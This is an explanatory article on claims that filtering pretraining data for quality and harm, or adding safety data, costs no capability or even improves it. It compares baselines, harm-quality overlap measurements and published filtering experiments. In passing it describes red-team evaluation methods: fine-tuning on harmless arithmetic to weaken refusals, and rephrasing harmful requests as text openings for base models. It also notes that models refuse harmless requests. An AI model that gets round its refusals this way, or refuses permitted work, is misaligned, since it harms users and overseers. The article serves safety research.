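# Claims of a negative alignment tax from quality filtering and safety data in pretraining

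## What is claimed, and what has to be compared

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a corpus of trillions of tokens, most of them from the web. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Developers have long done most of their safety work in post-training, but some researchers now do part of it in pretraining by removing harmful pages from the corpus, rewriting them, or adding text that shows good conduct.

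Any kind of safety work may reduce a model's capability. This loss is called the alignment tax, or safety tax, and is measured here as the drop in benchmark score relative to an otherwise identical model. Some researchers who curate pretraining text report no loss, and some report higher scores. A model that is safer than its comparison model and also scores higher has a negative alignment tax. If such cases are common, developers have a selfish reason to curate for safety. But whether the tax is negative depends a good deal on which model is chosen for comparison.

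### From web crawl to training corpus

The raw material is a crawl, a bulk download of web pages. It contains articles and forum threads, but also spam, menus, product lists and many copies of the same page. Deduplication removes the copies. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on a large model from the Chinese company Meituan, describes the common method, MinHash. MinHash gives each page a short numerical fingerprint so that software can find near-copies without comparing every pair in full.

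The quality filter comes next. It is a rule or classifier that removes text it rates as badly written, uninformative or unlike some chosen reference text. The LongCat pipeline filters in two stages, first using a classifier to remove plainly bad documents and then applying a finer screen for qualities such as fluency and completeness.

A harm filter removes text that is toxic, sexual, hateful or dangerous. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that most pretraining pipelines only block certain web addresses and explicit profanity, which removes little text. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built a more thorough filter in *Safety Pretraining*. They had GPT-4o-mini grade a sample of web pages from 0 (safe) to 5, with a short reason for each grade. They then graded the full corpus with both a small classifier trained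 on such grades and a 7-billion-parameter language model, and used the higher (more harmful) of the two grades to miss as few harmful pages as possible. A filter with that aim will also catch more harmless pages, and losing them could reduce the model's capability.

Quality and safety filters overlap. Sam and colleagues note that filtering for educational content, a quality measure, is also associated with lower toxicity. So a corpus filtered only for quality may already be somewhat safer than the crawl it came from.

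After filtering, developers mix their sources. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process for a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The team assembled a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens, including web pages, academic PDFs and code, and repeated the better pages more often. The LongCat team cut back on advertising, sports and job listings and raised the share of science.

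Midtraining comes last. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes it as a stage between pretraining and post-training that uses a smaller, higher-quality mixture and is meant to improve skills such as mathematics and reasoning. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, under 2 percent of the pretraining total. Developers choose this text to raise scores on code, mathematics and general knowledge, so a comparison between two models with different midtraining text is weak evidence about the effect of a harm filter applied earlier.

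### What the tests measure

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. ARC-Challenge covers school science, GSM8K covers arithmetic word problems, TriviaQA covers factual knowledge, and PIQA covers common sense about physical objects. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers, and papers on pretraining data tend to report an average over six to ten benchmarks.

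The models in these experiments are small, because each arm (each model that differs from the others only in the treatment under test) has to be trained from scratch. Ettinger and colleagues warn that small models often score no better than chance on mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, and that small gaps between them are hard to tell from noise. The 1.7-billion-parameter models of Sam and colleagues score between 19.7 and 22.9 percent on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five options would score 20 percent, and between 4.9 and 7.4 percent on GSM8K. A model that is already guessing can't score much lower, so an unchanged score is no evidence that curation did not reduce the model's ability. One remedy is to score the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which changes well before the percentage of correct answers does. Ettinger and colleagues built their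 small-scale test suite on that principle.

Safety tests mostly report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, so lower is safer. The timing of the measurement matters. Maini and colleagues measure the rate on the base model, after post-training, and again after further training on harmless arithmetic problems, which is known to weaken refusals. A base model doesn't converse, so they test it by rewriting harmful requests as the openings of texts and checking whether the model continues them. They also count refusals of harmless requests that merely sound alarming, since a model that refuses everything would have a perfect attack success rate but be useless. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also measures how many unsafe responses the model itself can classify as unsafe.

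### The tax as a subtraction

Write C for a model's average benchmark score. The tax is then

T = C(comparison model) − C(curated model)

A positive T is a loss from curation and a negative T is a gain. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the same subtraction for post-training, taking the pretrained model's score minus its score after safety training. The pretrained model is already available as the baseline in that setting. Testing a change to pretraining data instead requires training a second model from scratch and choosing its training data.

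A negative alignment tax requires a safety gain as well as a T below zero. If A is the attack success rate, the curated model must satisfy A(comparison model) − A(curated model) > 0, preferably on more than one kind of safety test. If T is below zero but safety doesn't improve, the developer has only found better training data. The safety condition can fail in practice, as in one experiment by Maini and colleagues where training on only the safest pages raised the attack success rate.

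A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the comparison. Suppose a laboratory's quality filter leaves 400 billion tokens of web text, and a harm filter then removes 40 billion of them. The laboratory's curated model, trained once through the remaining 360 billion tokens, scores 45.0. It could be compared with three other models.

| Comparison model | Tokens | Score | T |
|---|---|---|---|
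| Trained on the raw crawl | 400 billion | 40.0 | −5.0 |
| Trained on the whole quality-filtered corpus | 400 billion | 46.0 | +1.0 |
| Trained on a random nine-tenths of the quality-filtered corpus | 360 billion | 44.5 | −0.5 |

The same curated model has a large negative tax, a positive tax or a slightly negative one, depending on what it is compared with. The most impressive figure, −5.0, is also the least informative. It combines a 6-point gain from quality filtering with a 1-point loss from the harm filter applied afterwards. Nobody who trains a serious model today starts from the raw crawl, so hardly anyone faces the choice this figure describes.

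The other two answers are both defensible, but they address different questions. The loss of 1 point is what a laboratory should expect if it removes the harmful pages without replacing them. The gain of 0.5 comes from training both models on the same number of tokens, and it indicates that the discarded pages helped a little less, per token, than the average page. A laboratory could also equalise the token budget by enlarging the curated corpus with fresh or repeated pages. For large developers with text to spare, the equal budget is probably more realistic. Ettinger and colleagues used a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from a pool of 9 trillion, so a filter that removed a tenth of that pool would in principle have left more than enough for the mix.

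The last row is also hard to interpret, because two training runs on identical text get different scores if they differ in seed (the random starting point and data order). If that difference is commonly half a point, the −0.5 is not evidence of an effect.

### Where the phrase comes from

Early measurements of the alignment tax allowed for a gain in performance as well as a loss. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, headed one section "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses". They either put a prompt of fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant before each question, or trained the model to behave as if the prompt were there, which they called context distillation. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada,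 where the model must supply the last word of a passage, there was a small tax at every size, but changes in the formatting of the question moved the score much more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues cautioned that heavier interventions than these might well reduce performance.

Heavier interventions such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) soon followed. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns their preferences, and training pushes the language model towards answers the second model rates highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, reported that RLHF lowered scores on reading comprehension, sentence completion and French-to-English translation, and called this loss an "alignment tax". Mixing some pretraining updates into the RLHF training removed much of the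 loss.

A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reported severe taxes in small models and "alignment bonuses" in large ones. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher than the base models when they had to answer without worked examples, and about the same with them. Later writers on negative taxes cite this result, but it has several qualifications, most of them from the paper itself. The human feedback came from conversations with the 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data suited large models best. The questions listed the answer options, which tends to help large models and hurt small ones. On programming, a simple prompt did slightly better than all the feedback training. The training rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness together, and the comparison was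 with a base model trained for neither, so the benchmark gain can't be attributed to harmlessness.

Later work on post-training has again tended to report losses in capability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments by Huang and colleagues, who tuned a reasoning model on two safety datasets and found that the safer of the two resulting models was also the less capable. The survey's definition, under which safety tuning "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance, rules out a negative tax whatever the data show. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) more usefully argues that the size of the tax depends on the methods of training and evaluation, and recommends that researchers measure safety and usefulness together.

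A developer can also lose things other than benchmark score. Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) separates the performance tax from the development tax (researchers' time, computing, payment for human feedback) and the time-to-deployment tax (the delay before release). Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI at the time, already used the term "negative performance tax" for cases where benchmark scores rise. He defined the performance tax one capability at a time, which is useful because an average can hide a loss on arithmetic behind a gain on trivia. He also proposed a more practical unit, the extra computing that the safer model needs at the time of use to match the old performance. If the model must always generate two answers and keep the better one to do so, the tax is 100 percent.

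For pretraining data, the development tax is a substantial expense. Maini and colleagues used a language model to write more than 100 billion tokens of replacement text, and T doesn't include the cost of generating it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes ease of implementation in its notion of the safety tax because developers are more likely to adopt a technique that fits into their existing pipeline.

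"The case for a negative alignment tax" is the best-known statement of the stronger idea, that making a model safer might also make it more capable. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI alignment, whose *alignment tax* topic page lists it under 18 September 2024. The post argued that companies will not stop racing towards more capable systems, so the safety techniques most worth finding are those that also increase capability, because every competitor will adopt them unprompted. Its main example was RLHF, which made models less toxic and far more useful, and which all the leading laboratories adopted.

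One commenter on the post pointed out that "alignment tax" can refer to several quantities, including how much alignment work reduces the usefulness of AI on average, and how much harder it is to build the nearest safe transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one. The first can be negative while the second stays positive, because a technique that makes AI more useful in general may help the builders of a dangerous system just as much. The authors agreed, but said they valued such techniques for drawing developers towards safer designs.

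The other objection was to using the raw model as the baseline. If human raters were told to reward only helpfulness, regardless of harm, the resulting model would probably be at least as capable as one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Relative to the helpfulness-only model, harmlessness training still reduces capability, even though the two kinds of training together improve on the raw model. In pretraining, likewise, a corpus that has been cleaned, rewritten and made safer should be compared with the best corpus that the same effort could have produced without the safety aim.

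### Three claims under one name

Writers on pretraining data use "no tax" and "negative tax" for at least three different claims.

Claim (a) is that safety curation causes no measurable loss of capability. For example, Maini and colleagues report "no performance degradation" for their safety-pretrained model, and *Alignment Pretraining* reports a "marginal effect" on general capabilities. This claim is easy to make on weak evidence, because a noisy experiment finds no difference between almost any two models. Supporting it requires an upper limit on the loss. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation s of 0.5 points and each arm has n runs. The standard error of T is then s√(2/n). With one run per arm, the standard error is 0.7 and a 95 percent interval reaches about 1.4 points either side of the estimate, so an observed T of zero is compatible with a loss of more than a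 point. Four runs per arm halve the interval. The comparison model must also do clearly better than chance on the benchmarks.

Claim (b) is that the score rises because curation happens to remove poor text or add good text, so the safety label is incidental. To support it, researchers have to show either that the harmful pages were worse training text or that the added pages were better than those they replaced. They also have to show that harmless text of equal quality brings the same gain. If (b) is true, a developer with a good quality filter already has most of the benefit and could get the rest without considering safety. This is a good reason to expect a low tax, but it hardly justifies calling the tax negative, because the proper comparison model would also be trained on the better text.

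Claim (c) is that the safety content itself teaches the model something useful, for instance that explanations of why an act is harmful give it practice in reasoning about causes and consequences. This is the only one of the three claims in which the same thing improves both safety and capability. It also needs the most evidence. Models trained on the safety text have to outperform models trained on harmless text of the same quality, style and amount, a control arm that most experiments lack, and the gain should show up on benchmarks unrelated to ethics.

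A table from Sam and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell which claim a result supports. They trained four models on 600 billion tokens each, adding rewritten harmful pages and refusals from the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or never. The fourth model was trained only on safe pages. Average scores were 37.2, 36.7, 35.6 and 36.1 percent, respectively, and Sam and colleagues remark that earlier safety data seems to go with higher capability. Compared with the safe-pages-only model, T is −1.1 for the earliest start and +0.5 for the latest.

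Most of the gain comes from TriviaQA, where the score more than doubles, from 6.0 to 12.7 percent. Without that benchmark, the average advantage of the earliest start shrinks to about 0.2 points. A jump in factual recall looks more like the return of facts that strict filtering had removed than an effect of learning about ethics. That would make it a case of (b), though the table can't exclude (c). The table also has no model trained on the ordinary, unfiltered mixture, so T can't be worked out from these numbers for a developer who now does no safety curation.

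## Measuring whether harmful text is also poor text

Claim (b) assumes that harmful pages are worse training text than the rest of the corpus. If they are, a harm filter also acts as a weak quality filter, and the alignment tax should be low or even negative. Removing harmful pages that are about as good as the rest discards a little useful text and improves nothing. Anyone with a sample of the corpus can check the assumption before training a model.

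### The cross-table

Researchers can measure the overlap by scoring the same documents for both harm and quality, then counting how often the two labels coincide. The sample should come from the point in the pipeline where the harm filter would run, since earlier steps may already have removed pages that are both harmful and poor. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which describes a small Hindi language model, used a larger language model to grade 320,000 documents on separate five-level scales for educational usefulness and toxicity. The grades are public, so others can compute the overlap for Hindi. The "data safety report card" that Maini and colleagues propose for pretraining corpora includes the distribution of safety grades and the frequency of harmful content in each part of the corpus, but not quality scores.

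In an invented example, a corpus has 1,000,000 documents. A harm classifier labels 5 percent of them harmful, and a quality classifier labels 50 percent of them low quality. Of the documents labeled harmful, 70 percent are also labeled low quality.

| | Low quality | Acceptable quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 35,000 | 15,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmless | 465,000 | 485,000 | 950,000 |
| Total | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

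If harm and quality were unrelated, half of the harmful documents, or 25,000, would be low quality. The actual number is 35,000. The correlation between two yes-or-no labels, called the phi coefficient, is based on that difference:

φ = (0.035 − 0.025) / √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.09

φ is 0 when two labels are unrelated and 1 when they are identical, but it can't get near 1 in this corpus because there are ten times as many low-quality documents as harmful ones. Even if every harmful document were low quality, φ would be only 0.23. Reporting the correlation of 0.09 without the document counts therefore makes the overlap look less important than it is.

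On its own, the quality filter removes 500,000 documents, including 35,000 of the harmful ones. The remaining 500,000 contain 15,000 harmful documents, so the harmful share falls from 5 percent to 3 percent. The harm filter on its own removes 50,000 documents and leaves 465,000 low-quality ones among 950,000, so the low-quality share falls only from 50 percent to 48.9 percent. Quality filtering can thus reduce harm far more than harm filtering can raise quality, even though both effects come from the same 35,000 documents that are both harmful and low-quality.

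The asymmetry comes from the sizes of the two groups. Let h be the harmful share of the corpus, l the low-quality share, and q the share of harmful documents that are low quality. The harm filter lowers the low-quality share by h(q − l)/(1 − h). If h is 5 percent and l is 50 percent, the reduction is at most 2.6 percentage points, reached when q is 100 percent.

Suppose that removing all the low-quality text would raise a model's benchmark score by 6 points, and that removing part of it would bring a proportional part of the gain. The harm filter would then add about 0.13 points, or 0.3 points if every harmful document were low quality. Either gain would be hard to detect if runs that differ only in seed commonly differ by half a point. The gain could be larger if harmful pages damage training much more than other low-quality pages do, but quality scores can't show that they do.

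The limit is looser when a filter removes more text, and the amount removed depends heavily on the cut-off. In *Dolma*, which documents an open corpus of three trillion tokens, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) tried two cut-offs for their classifiers of hate speech and sexual content. The looser one removed between 5.5 and 7.3 percent of the web text, and the stricter one between 29.1 and 34.9 percent. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tried five toxicity cut-offs on C4, a cleaned web crawl, and removed between 2 and 39 percent of it. If a filter flagged 30 percent of the invented corpus, and 70 percent of those documents were poor, removing them would lower the low-quality share to 41 percent, which might well raise benchmark scores. But the stricter Dolma cut-off was 0.0004 on a scale from 0 to 1, chosen to catch even slightly toxic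 sentences, so a gain from a filter that broad would be weak evidence about text that most people would call harmful.

A correlation across the whole corpus can also come entirely from subject matter. Suppose 100,000 of the invented documents come from adult sites and forums. Of these, 27.5 percent are harmful, and 90 percent of both the harmful and the harmless ones are low quality. Of the other 900,000 documents, 2.5 percent are harmful, and 45.6 percent of both the harmful and the harmless ones are low quality. Combining the two groups gives the table above, although harm and quality are unrelated within each group.

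This matters because many pipelines block adult sites by web address before they do anything else. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for instance, removed 5.5 percent of its deduplicated web documents with a blocklist of spam and adult sites before scoring any text. If a blocklist removed the whole first group from the invented corpus, the harmful share of the rest would be 2.5 percent both before and after quality filtering. So researchers should repeat the cross-table for each domain, and also with a second harm classifier and a second quality classifier.

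### Measurements on real corpora

Longpre and colleagues compared toxicity and quality in C4 and in the Pile, a collection of 22 sources including books, computer code and medical papers. They measured toxicity with the Perspective API, an online service that grades text for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity groups. They measured quality with the classifier that Google had applied to its PaLM model's training data. They found that high toxicity and low quality were "not well-aligned", though they had thought it reasonable to expect toxic text to be poor text. Documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than those with low toxicity scores. High-quality and low-quality documents differed little in toxicity, profanity or sexual content.

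They suggest that books are part of the explanation. Books in the Pile scored well above the dataset's average on profanity, toxicity and sexual content, but also on quality. They contain strong language and erotic scenes, but their sentences are edited and meaningful. Length may also matter, since documents in the high-toxicity group were 2.5 times as long as the average in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile. A long document has more room for an offensive passage, and may also resemble the books and encyclopedia articles that the quality classifier scores highly. Comparing only documents of similar length would separate these explanations.

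Both corpora had already gone through basic cleaning, which removed the worst spam before the measurement, so the link between harm and poor quality could be stronger in a raw crawl. Cleaned text is still the relevant population for a developer considering adding a harm filter to an existing pipeline. Later snapshots of C4 also had slightly lower toxicity scores and lower quality scores than earlier ones. All of these comparisons use averages, which indicate the direction of the relationship but don't show how many documents fall into each combination of harm and quality.

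Soldaini and colleagues were surprised to find that their quality, content and deduplication filters "overlap very little" in the text they remove. The combined filters therefore removed too much text, so the team settled for the more lenient harm cut-off to keep the corpus large enough.

Harm and quality can be usefully related even when few documents fail both filters. In the invented corpus, the two filters together would remove 515,000 documents, of which 6.8 percent would fail both. If harm and quality were unrelated, the figure would be 4.8 percent. Both overlaps are small, but the quality filter would lower the harmful share of the corpus by two fifths in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. Overlap is therefore informative only when compared with the overlap expected by chance.

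The Dolma quality filter was also a set of rules about form, such as removing paragraphs that don't end in punctuation. There is no obvious reason such rules would catch hate speech. They didn't agree with another measure of quality either. When Soldaini and colleagues sorted pages by their resemblance to Wikipedia, the proportions of pages with high, medium and low resemblance were the same before and after filtering.

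In the broadest survey of the web itself, *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA trained classifiers for toxicity, quality, subject and type of document. They ran them over more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl, the public archive from which most web corpora come. Adult sites and online communities had the most toxic content and were mostly of low quality, as claim (b) would predict. But "sensitive subjects", a category that includes war and protest, had the third-highest share of high-quality documents and also scored high for toxicity. Most of those documents were news articles. So harm and poor quality go together in some domains but not in others, and how closely they go together across a whole corpus depends on how much of each domain it contains.

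Some of the overlap that Parmar and colleagues found follows from their definitions. They trained the quality classifier on 25,000 pages labelled by people who were told that pornographic, profane or toxic text "is de facto low quality". A well-written but abusive page would therefore count as low quality. A correlation computed from these labels would overstate how badly harmful pages are written and would be no evidence that they are worse for training.

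Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, report something closer to a cross-table. They took five samples of about 100,000 English documents each from an August 2024 crawl and selected the text that mentions people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database. They flagged harmful sentences with two word lists and three toxicity classifiers. Then they built two quality filters in the style of GPT-3's, one trained to recognise text like Wikipedia and the other text like OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. The last column below applies their percentages to a starting harmful share of 5 percent.

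| Reference text for the quality filter | Share of all sentences kept | Share of harmful sentences kept | Harmful share after filtering, if 5% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 85% | 90.5% | 5.3% |
| OpenWebText | 55% | 69.3% | 6.3% |

Both filters kept harmful sentences more often than other sentences, so filtering for quality made the remaining text slightly more harmful. (The paper's running text gives 93.5 percent instead of 90.5, which would make the Wikipedia filter's effect a little stronger.) Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that quality is not a proxy for safety.

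That seems right for these filters, but the sample is unusual. Sentences about people well known enough to be in Wikidata come largely from news, biography and entertainment pages, so the sample excludes much of the web's anonymous spam and pornography. The harm label is also loose, because a single listed word flags a sentence. The result is consistent with the "sensitive subjects" of Parmar and colleagues, where a well-written page about an ugly subject scores high on both harm and quality. It doesn't rule out a positive overlap between harmful and poor text in the rest of the crawl.

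Together, the measurements give claim (b) little support for the corpora that developers train on. The overlap between harmful and poor text seems to be strongest in adult and forum pages, which a blocklist can easily remove. Elsewhere the overlap is weak, and sometimes harmful text is of higher quality than other text.

### What quality classifiers respond to

The measurements partly disagree because "quality" means something different in each of them. A typical quality classifier learns to tell a reference collection from ordinary web pages, then scores a page by its resemblance to the reference. Longpre and colleagues list the reference collections that several developers chose. For GPT-3, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, while for LLaMA, Meta used pages that Wikipedia cites. None of these collections excludes violence or sex, and a classifier trained on novels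 would not learn from them to penalise either. Soldaini and colleagues think "quality filter" is a misleading name, and cite Gururangan and colleagues (2022) for the view that the selection criteria are "inherently ideological".

Such classifiers also mark useful text as poor. In the Pile, medical papers, academic writing and code all received low quality scores, presumably because they look little like the reference text. Simple rules can also discard useful text. Li and colleagues found that a common rule against pages with too few alphabetic characters, meant to catch garbled text, was discarding mathematics. They loosened or dropped eight such rules and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code. This stage then kept 34.2 billion documents, instead of the 12.7 billion that the traditional rules would have kept.

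*CuraWeb* also shows that different measures of quality are only loosely related. Li and colleagues graded each page on nine scales, including safety. Coherence had a correlation of 0.61 with logic but only 0.18 with educational value, which had no correlation above 0.34 with any other quality scale shown. A harmful page could easily be coherent and well written but have no educational value. Whether harmful text is also poor text may therefore depend on the scale, and the scale that matters for the alignment tax is the one that best predicts benchmark scores.

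That makes it easier to interpret the remark by Sam and colleagues that filtering for educational content goes with lower toxicity, which seems to contradict Longpre and colleagues. Sam and colleagues support the remark by citing work on Microsoft's phi models, whose developers selected text for educational value, and on FineWeb, the web corpus from which the educational subset FineWeb-Edu comes. They don't provide a cross-table of their own. They add, citing Vidgen and colleagues (2024), that harmful examples remain even in educational datasets. Their own experiment supports this, since they describe its safety data as rewritten versions of harmful pages from FineWeb-Edu.

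Even so, the remark is plausible. The FineWeb-Edu classifier learned from the grades of language models prompted to rate educational value, which few abusive or pornographic pages have. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that classifiers of this kind favour particular subjects. If those subjects have little toxic content, an educational filter will lower toxicity by changing what the corpus is about. A table of results for each domain would show whether the filter also lowers toxicity within subjects.

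The same paper found that style strongly affects these scores. Web pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia scored higher than the originals in all 26 domains. When three people graded each of 100 documents by the FineWeb-Edu criteria, their grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's. That figure probably exaggerates the usual gap, because the sample came from pages where rewriting had changed the classifier's score the most. But it suggests that some of the preference for an encyclopedic tone was already present in the language model's grades before any classifier learned from them. A harmful page in the same tone could presumably score well too. Most filters are even less sensitive to truth than to tone. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) tested public curation pipelines and concluded that they keep documents for their format without checking whether the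 content is correct.

Random errors in either label pull a measured correlation towards zero, so the true relationship between harm and quality may be stronger than it appears in published comparisons. Errors that the two labels share can push the correlation in either direction. Li and colleagues, for example, used GPT-4o to produce the training grades for safety and all the quality scales. When one model grades both, part of any correlation may come from the grader rather than the pages, so it is safer to take the two labels from unrelated classifiers.

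### What harm classifiers respond to

Harm classifiers make many of their errors by flagging harmless text because of the subject or group of people it mentions. The Perspective API was trained on comments from online forums, where a mention of sex or race is more likely to be part of an insult than in a history book. Longpre and colleagues note that it labels some neutral text as toxic, though it is still much more accurate than word lists.

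The benchmark by Stranisci and Hardmeier includes two word lists. The one used to build C4 mostly caught pornographic terms. The other, drawn from a hate speech database, had "slave", "married to" and "of white" among its five most frequent matches. Those phrases are common in biographies and histories, which quality classifiers tend to keep.

The classifiers often disagreed. On the same text, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and the classifier used for Dolma flagged 2,649. Profanity-check also flagged 90 percent of the sentences that Perspective flagged, but only 35.8 percent of those that the Dolma classifier flagged. Since two harm filters can remove largely different text, a correlation between harm and quality that holds for one may not hold for the other. Parmar and colleagues found a high correlation of 0.8 between their toxicity classifier and Perspective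 on 50,000 web documents, but they had built their classifier to reproduce Perspective's behaviour, so the result isn't an independent check.

The errors also affect some groups more than others. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared how often each filter removed mentions of men and women, and of people of Western and what they call post-colonial origin. All five harm filters removed mentions of women at the highest rate. The C4 word list removed 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men, and the Dolma classifier removed 0.9 and 0.3 percent. The most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common occupations of Western women in the sample. So some of the difference comes from the pages' subject matter, and the filter's designers may have wanted those pages removed.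 The quality filters had the opposite bias. The one trained on OpenWebText removed 44.6 percent of the mentions of Western men and 33.1 percent of those of Western women.

These biases affect the alignment tax as well as fairness. The harm filter in the invented corpus removes 15,000 documents of acceptable quality, or 3 percent of all the good text. The real measurements suggest that such documents are concentrated in war reporting, fiction, biography and history, so a model could lose a good part of what it would have learned about a few subjects. Losing a random 3 percent, by comparison, would show up on hardly any benchmark. The effect on the model's average score depends on whether the benchmarks cover the affected subjects.

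Better labels could reduce the loss. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) introduces HarmFormer, a classifier that labels each page as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm. Topical pages deal with a harmful subject without being toxic. Even with this extra label, most of the pages that HarmFormer wrongly flagged as toxic were reporting on harm. A cross-table with separate rows for topical and toxic pages would show how much of the well-written "harmful" text is reporting. If most of it is, a filter that spared those pages would remove mainly poor text, and a low alignment tax would be more likely than the measurements by Longpre and colleagues imply.

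## Removing harmful text and comparing benchmark scores

Comparing harm labels with quality labels can only suggest how a harm filter will affect a model. A direct test requires training one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus. Three teams did this with toxicity filters between 2021 and 2024. Two found that filtering mostly lowered benchmark scores, and the third found that it raised them. More recent experiments have tested filters for dangerous knowledge instead, and the strongest claim made for these filters is that they don't reduce general ability.

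### An early estimate of the cost

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 for *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They scored every document with the Perspective API and removed those above a cut-off of 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85, 57 or 22 percent of the corpus. All the models trained for 300,000 steps, whatever the size of their corpus, and the team saw no signs of overfitting on the smaller corpora.

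| Documents kept | LAMBADA accuracy | Loss on least toxic text | Loss on most toxic text | Chance of toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50.1% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 0.44 |
| 85% | 48.5% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 0.28 |
| 57% | 43.9% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 0.20 |
| 22% | 34.9% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 0.17 |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in unseen text, so lower is better. The last column is the chance that Perspective rates at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless opening as toxic.

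On LAMBADA, the alignment tax is 1.6, 6.2 and 15.2 points for the three filters. A model with 70 percent fewer parameters (417 million), trained on the whole of C4, scored 41.9 percent, so the strictest filter lowered the score more than this reduction in size did. People who read samples rated the continuations from the filtered and unfiltered models as about equally grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the opening.

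The losses in the table suggest less harm. On the least toxic documents, the models that had lost 15 or 43 percent of the corpus predicted almost as well as the unfiltered model. Filtering mostly worsened the prediction of toxic text, which a developer may not mind. On Wikipedia articles, the loss rose a little, from 2.87 to 2.93 and 2.97 for the two milder filters. LAMBADA scores may overstate the general effect because the passages come from novels, and fiction tends to have high toxicity scores. A filter that discards a lot of fiction could lower the LAMBADA score without doing much harm elsewhere.

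These filters also removed far more than toxic text. They were applied to the C4 corpus, which already excluded every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that only 0.6 percent of C4 documents have a Perspective score of 0.5 or more. The score is meant to be the probability that a reader would find the text toxic. Even the mildest filter discarded about 25 times that many documents, so the experiment measures the effect of extremely cautious filtering. Removing only the 0.6 percent would probably have had no detectable effect on LAMBADA.

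Filtering also worsened predictions more for some demographic groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women than on those about men. Among the ethnic groups tested, the decline was largest for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. The decline was also larger for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in the English associated with white Americans.

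Instead of filtering the corpus, a developer could screen the model's output. Welbl and colleagues had the unfiltered model write up to four continuations, stopping at the first that a separate classifier rated as very unlikely to be toxic. If none passed, they kept the one rated least likely to be toxic. This reduced the chance of toxic output after a harmless opening from 0.44 to 0.05, compared with 0.17 for the strictest pretraining filter. Screening doesn't change the model, so the model loses no knowledge. It requires at most three extra continuations, so the tax is at most 300 percent in Leike's unit of extra computing at the time of use. But anyone who downloads the model's weights can skip the screening, so a developer of open models has more reason to filter the corpus.

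### Toxicity and quality filters on the same corpus

Longpre and colleagues tried both kinds of filter on a version of C4 that kept the pages with listed obscenities. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for each filter setting. To measure capability, they fine-tuned each model on Natural Questions, a set of search queries with answers from Wikipedia, and then tested it on about thirty question-answering datasets. To measure safety, they prompted the models without fine-tuning them and scored the output with Perspective.

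The table gives changes relative to the model trained on unfiltered C4, so a rise in the benchmark score is a negative T.

| Text removed | Data kept | Benchmark score | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quality, cut-off 0.975 | 91% | +2.5% | +7.3% |
| Lowest quality, cut-off 0.95 | 84% | +1.0% | +10.4% |
| Lowest quality, cut-off 0.9 | 73% | +1.2% | +11.1% |
| Lowest quality, cut-off 0.7 | 46% | +0.7% | +9.6% |
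| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% | +9.7% |
| Most toxic, cut-off 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% | 0.0% |
| Most toxic, cut-off 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% | −9.0% |
| Most toxic, cut-off 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% | −23.8% |
| Most toxic, cut-off 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% | −35.0% |
| Most toxic, cut-off 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% | −52.1% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% | +15.6% |

None of the eleven filters gave a negative alignment tax. All the quality filters raised the benchmark score, but none made the output less toxic. Four of the five toxicity filters made the output less toxic and lowered the score. The fifth, which removed only 2 percent of the data, raised the score by 0.2 percent but left toxic output unchanged. Without the toxicity measurement, that result would look like a small negative tax.

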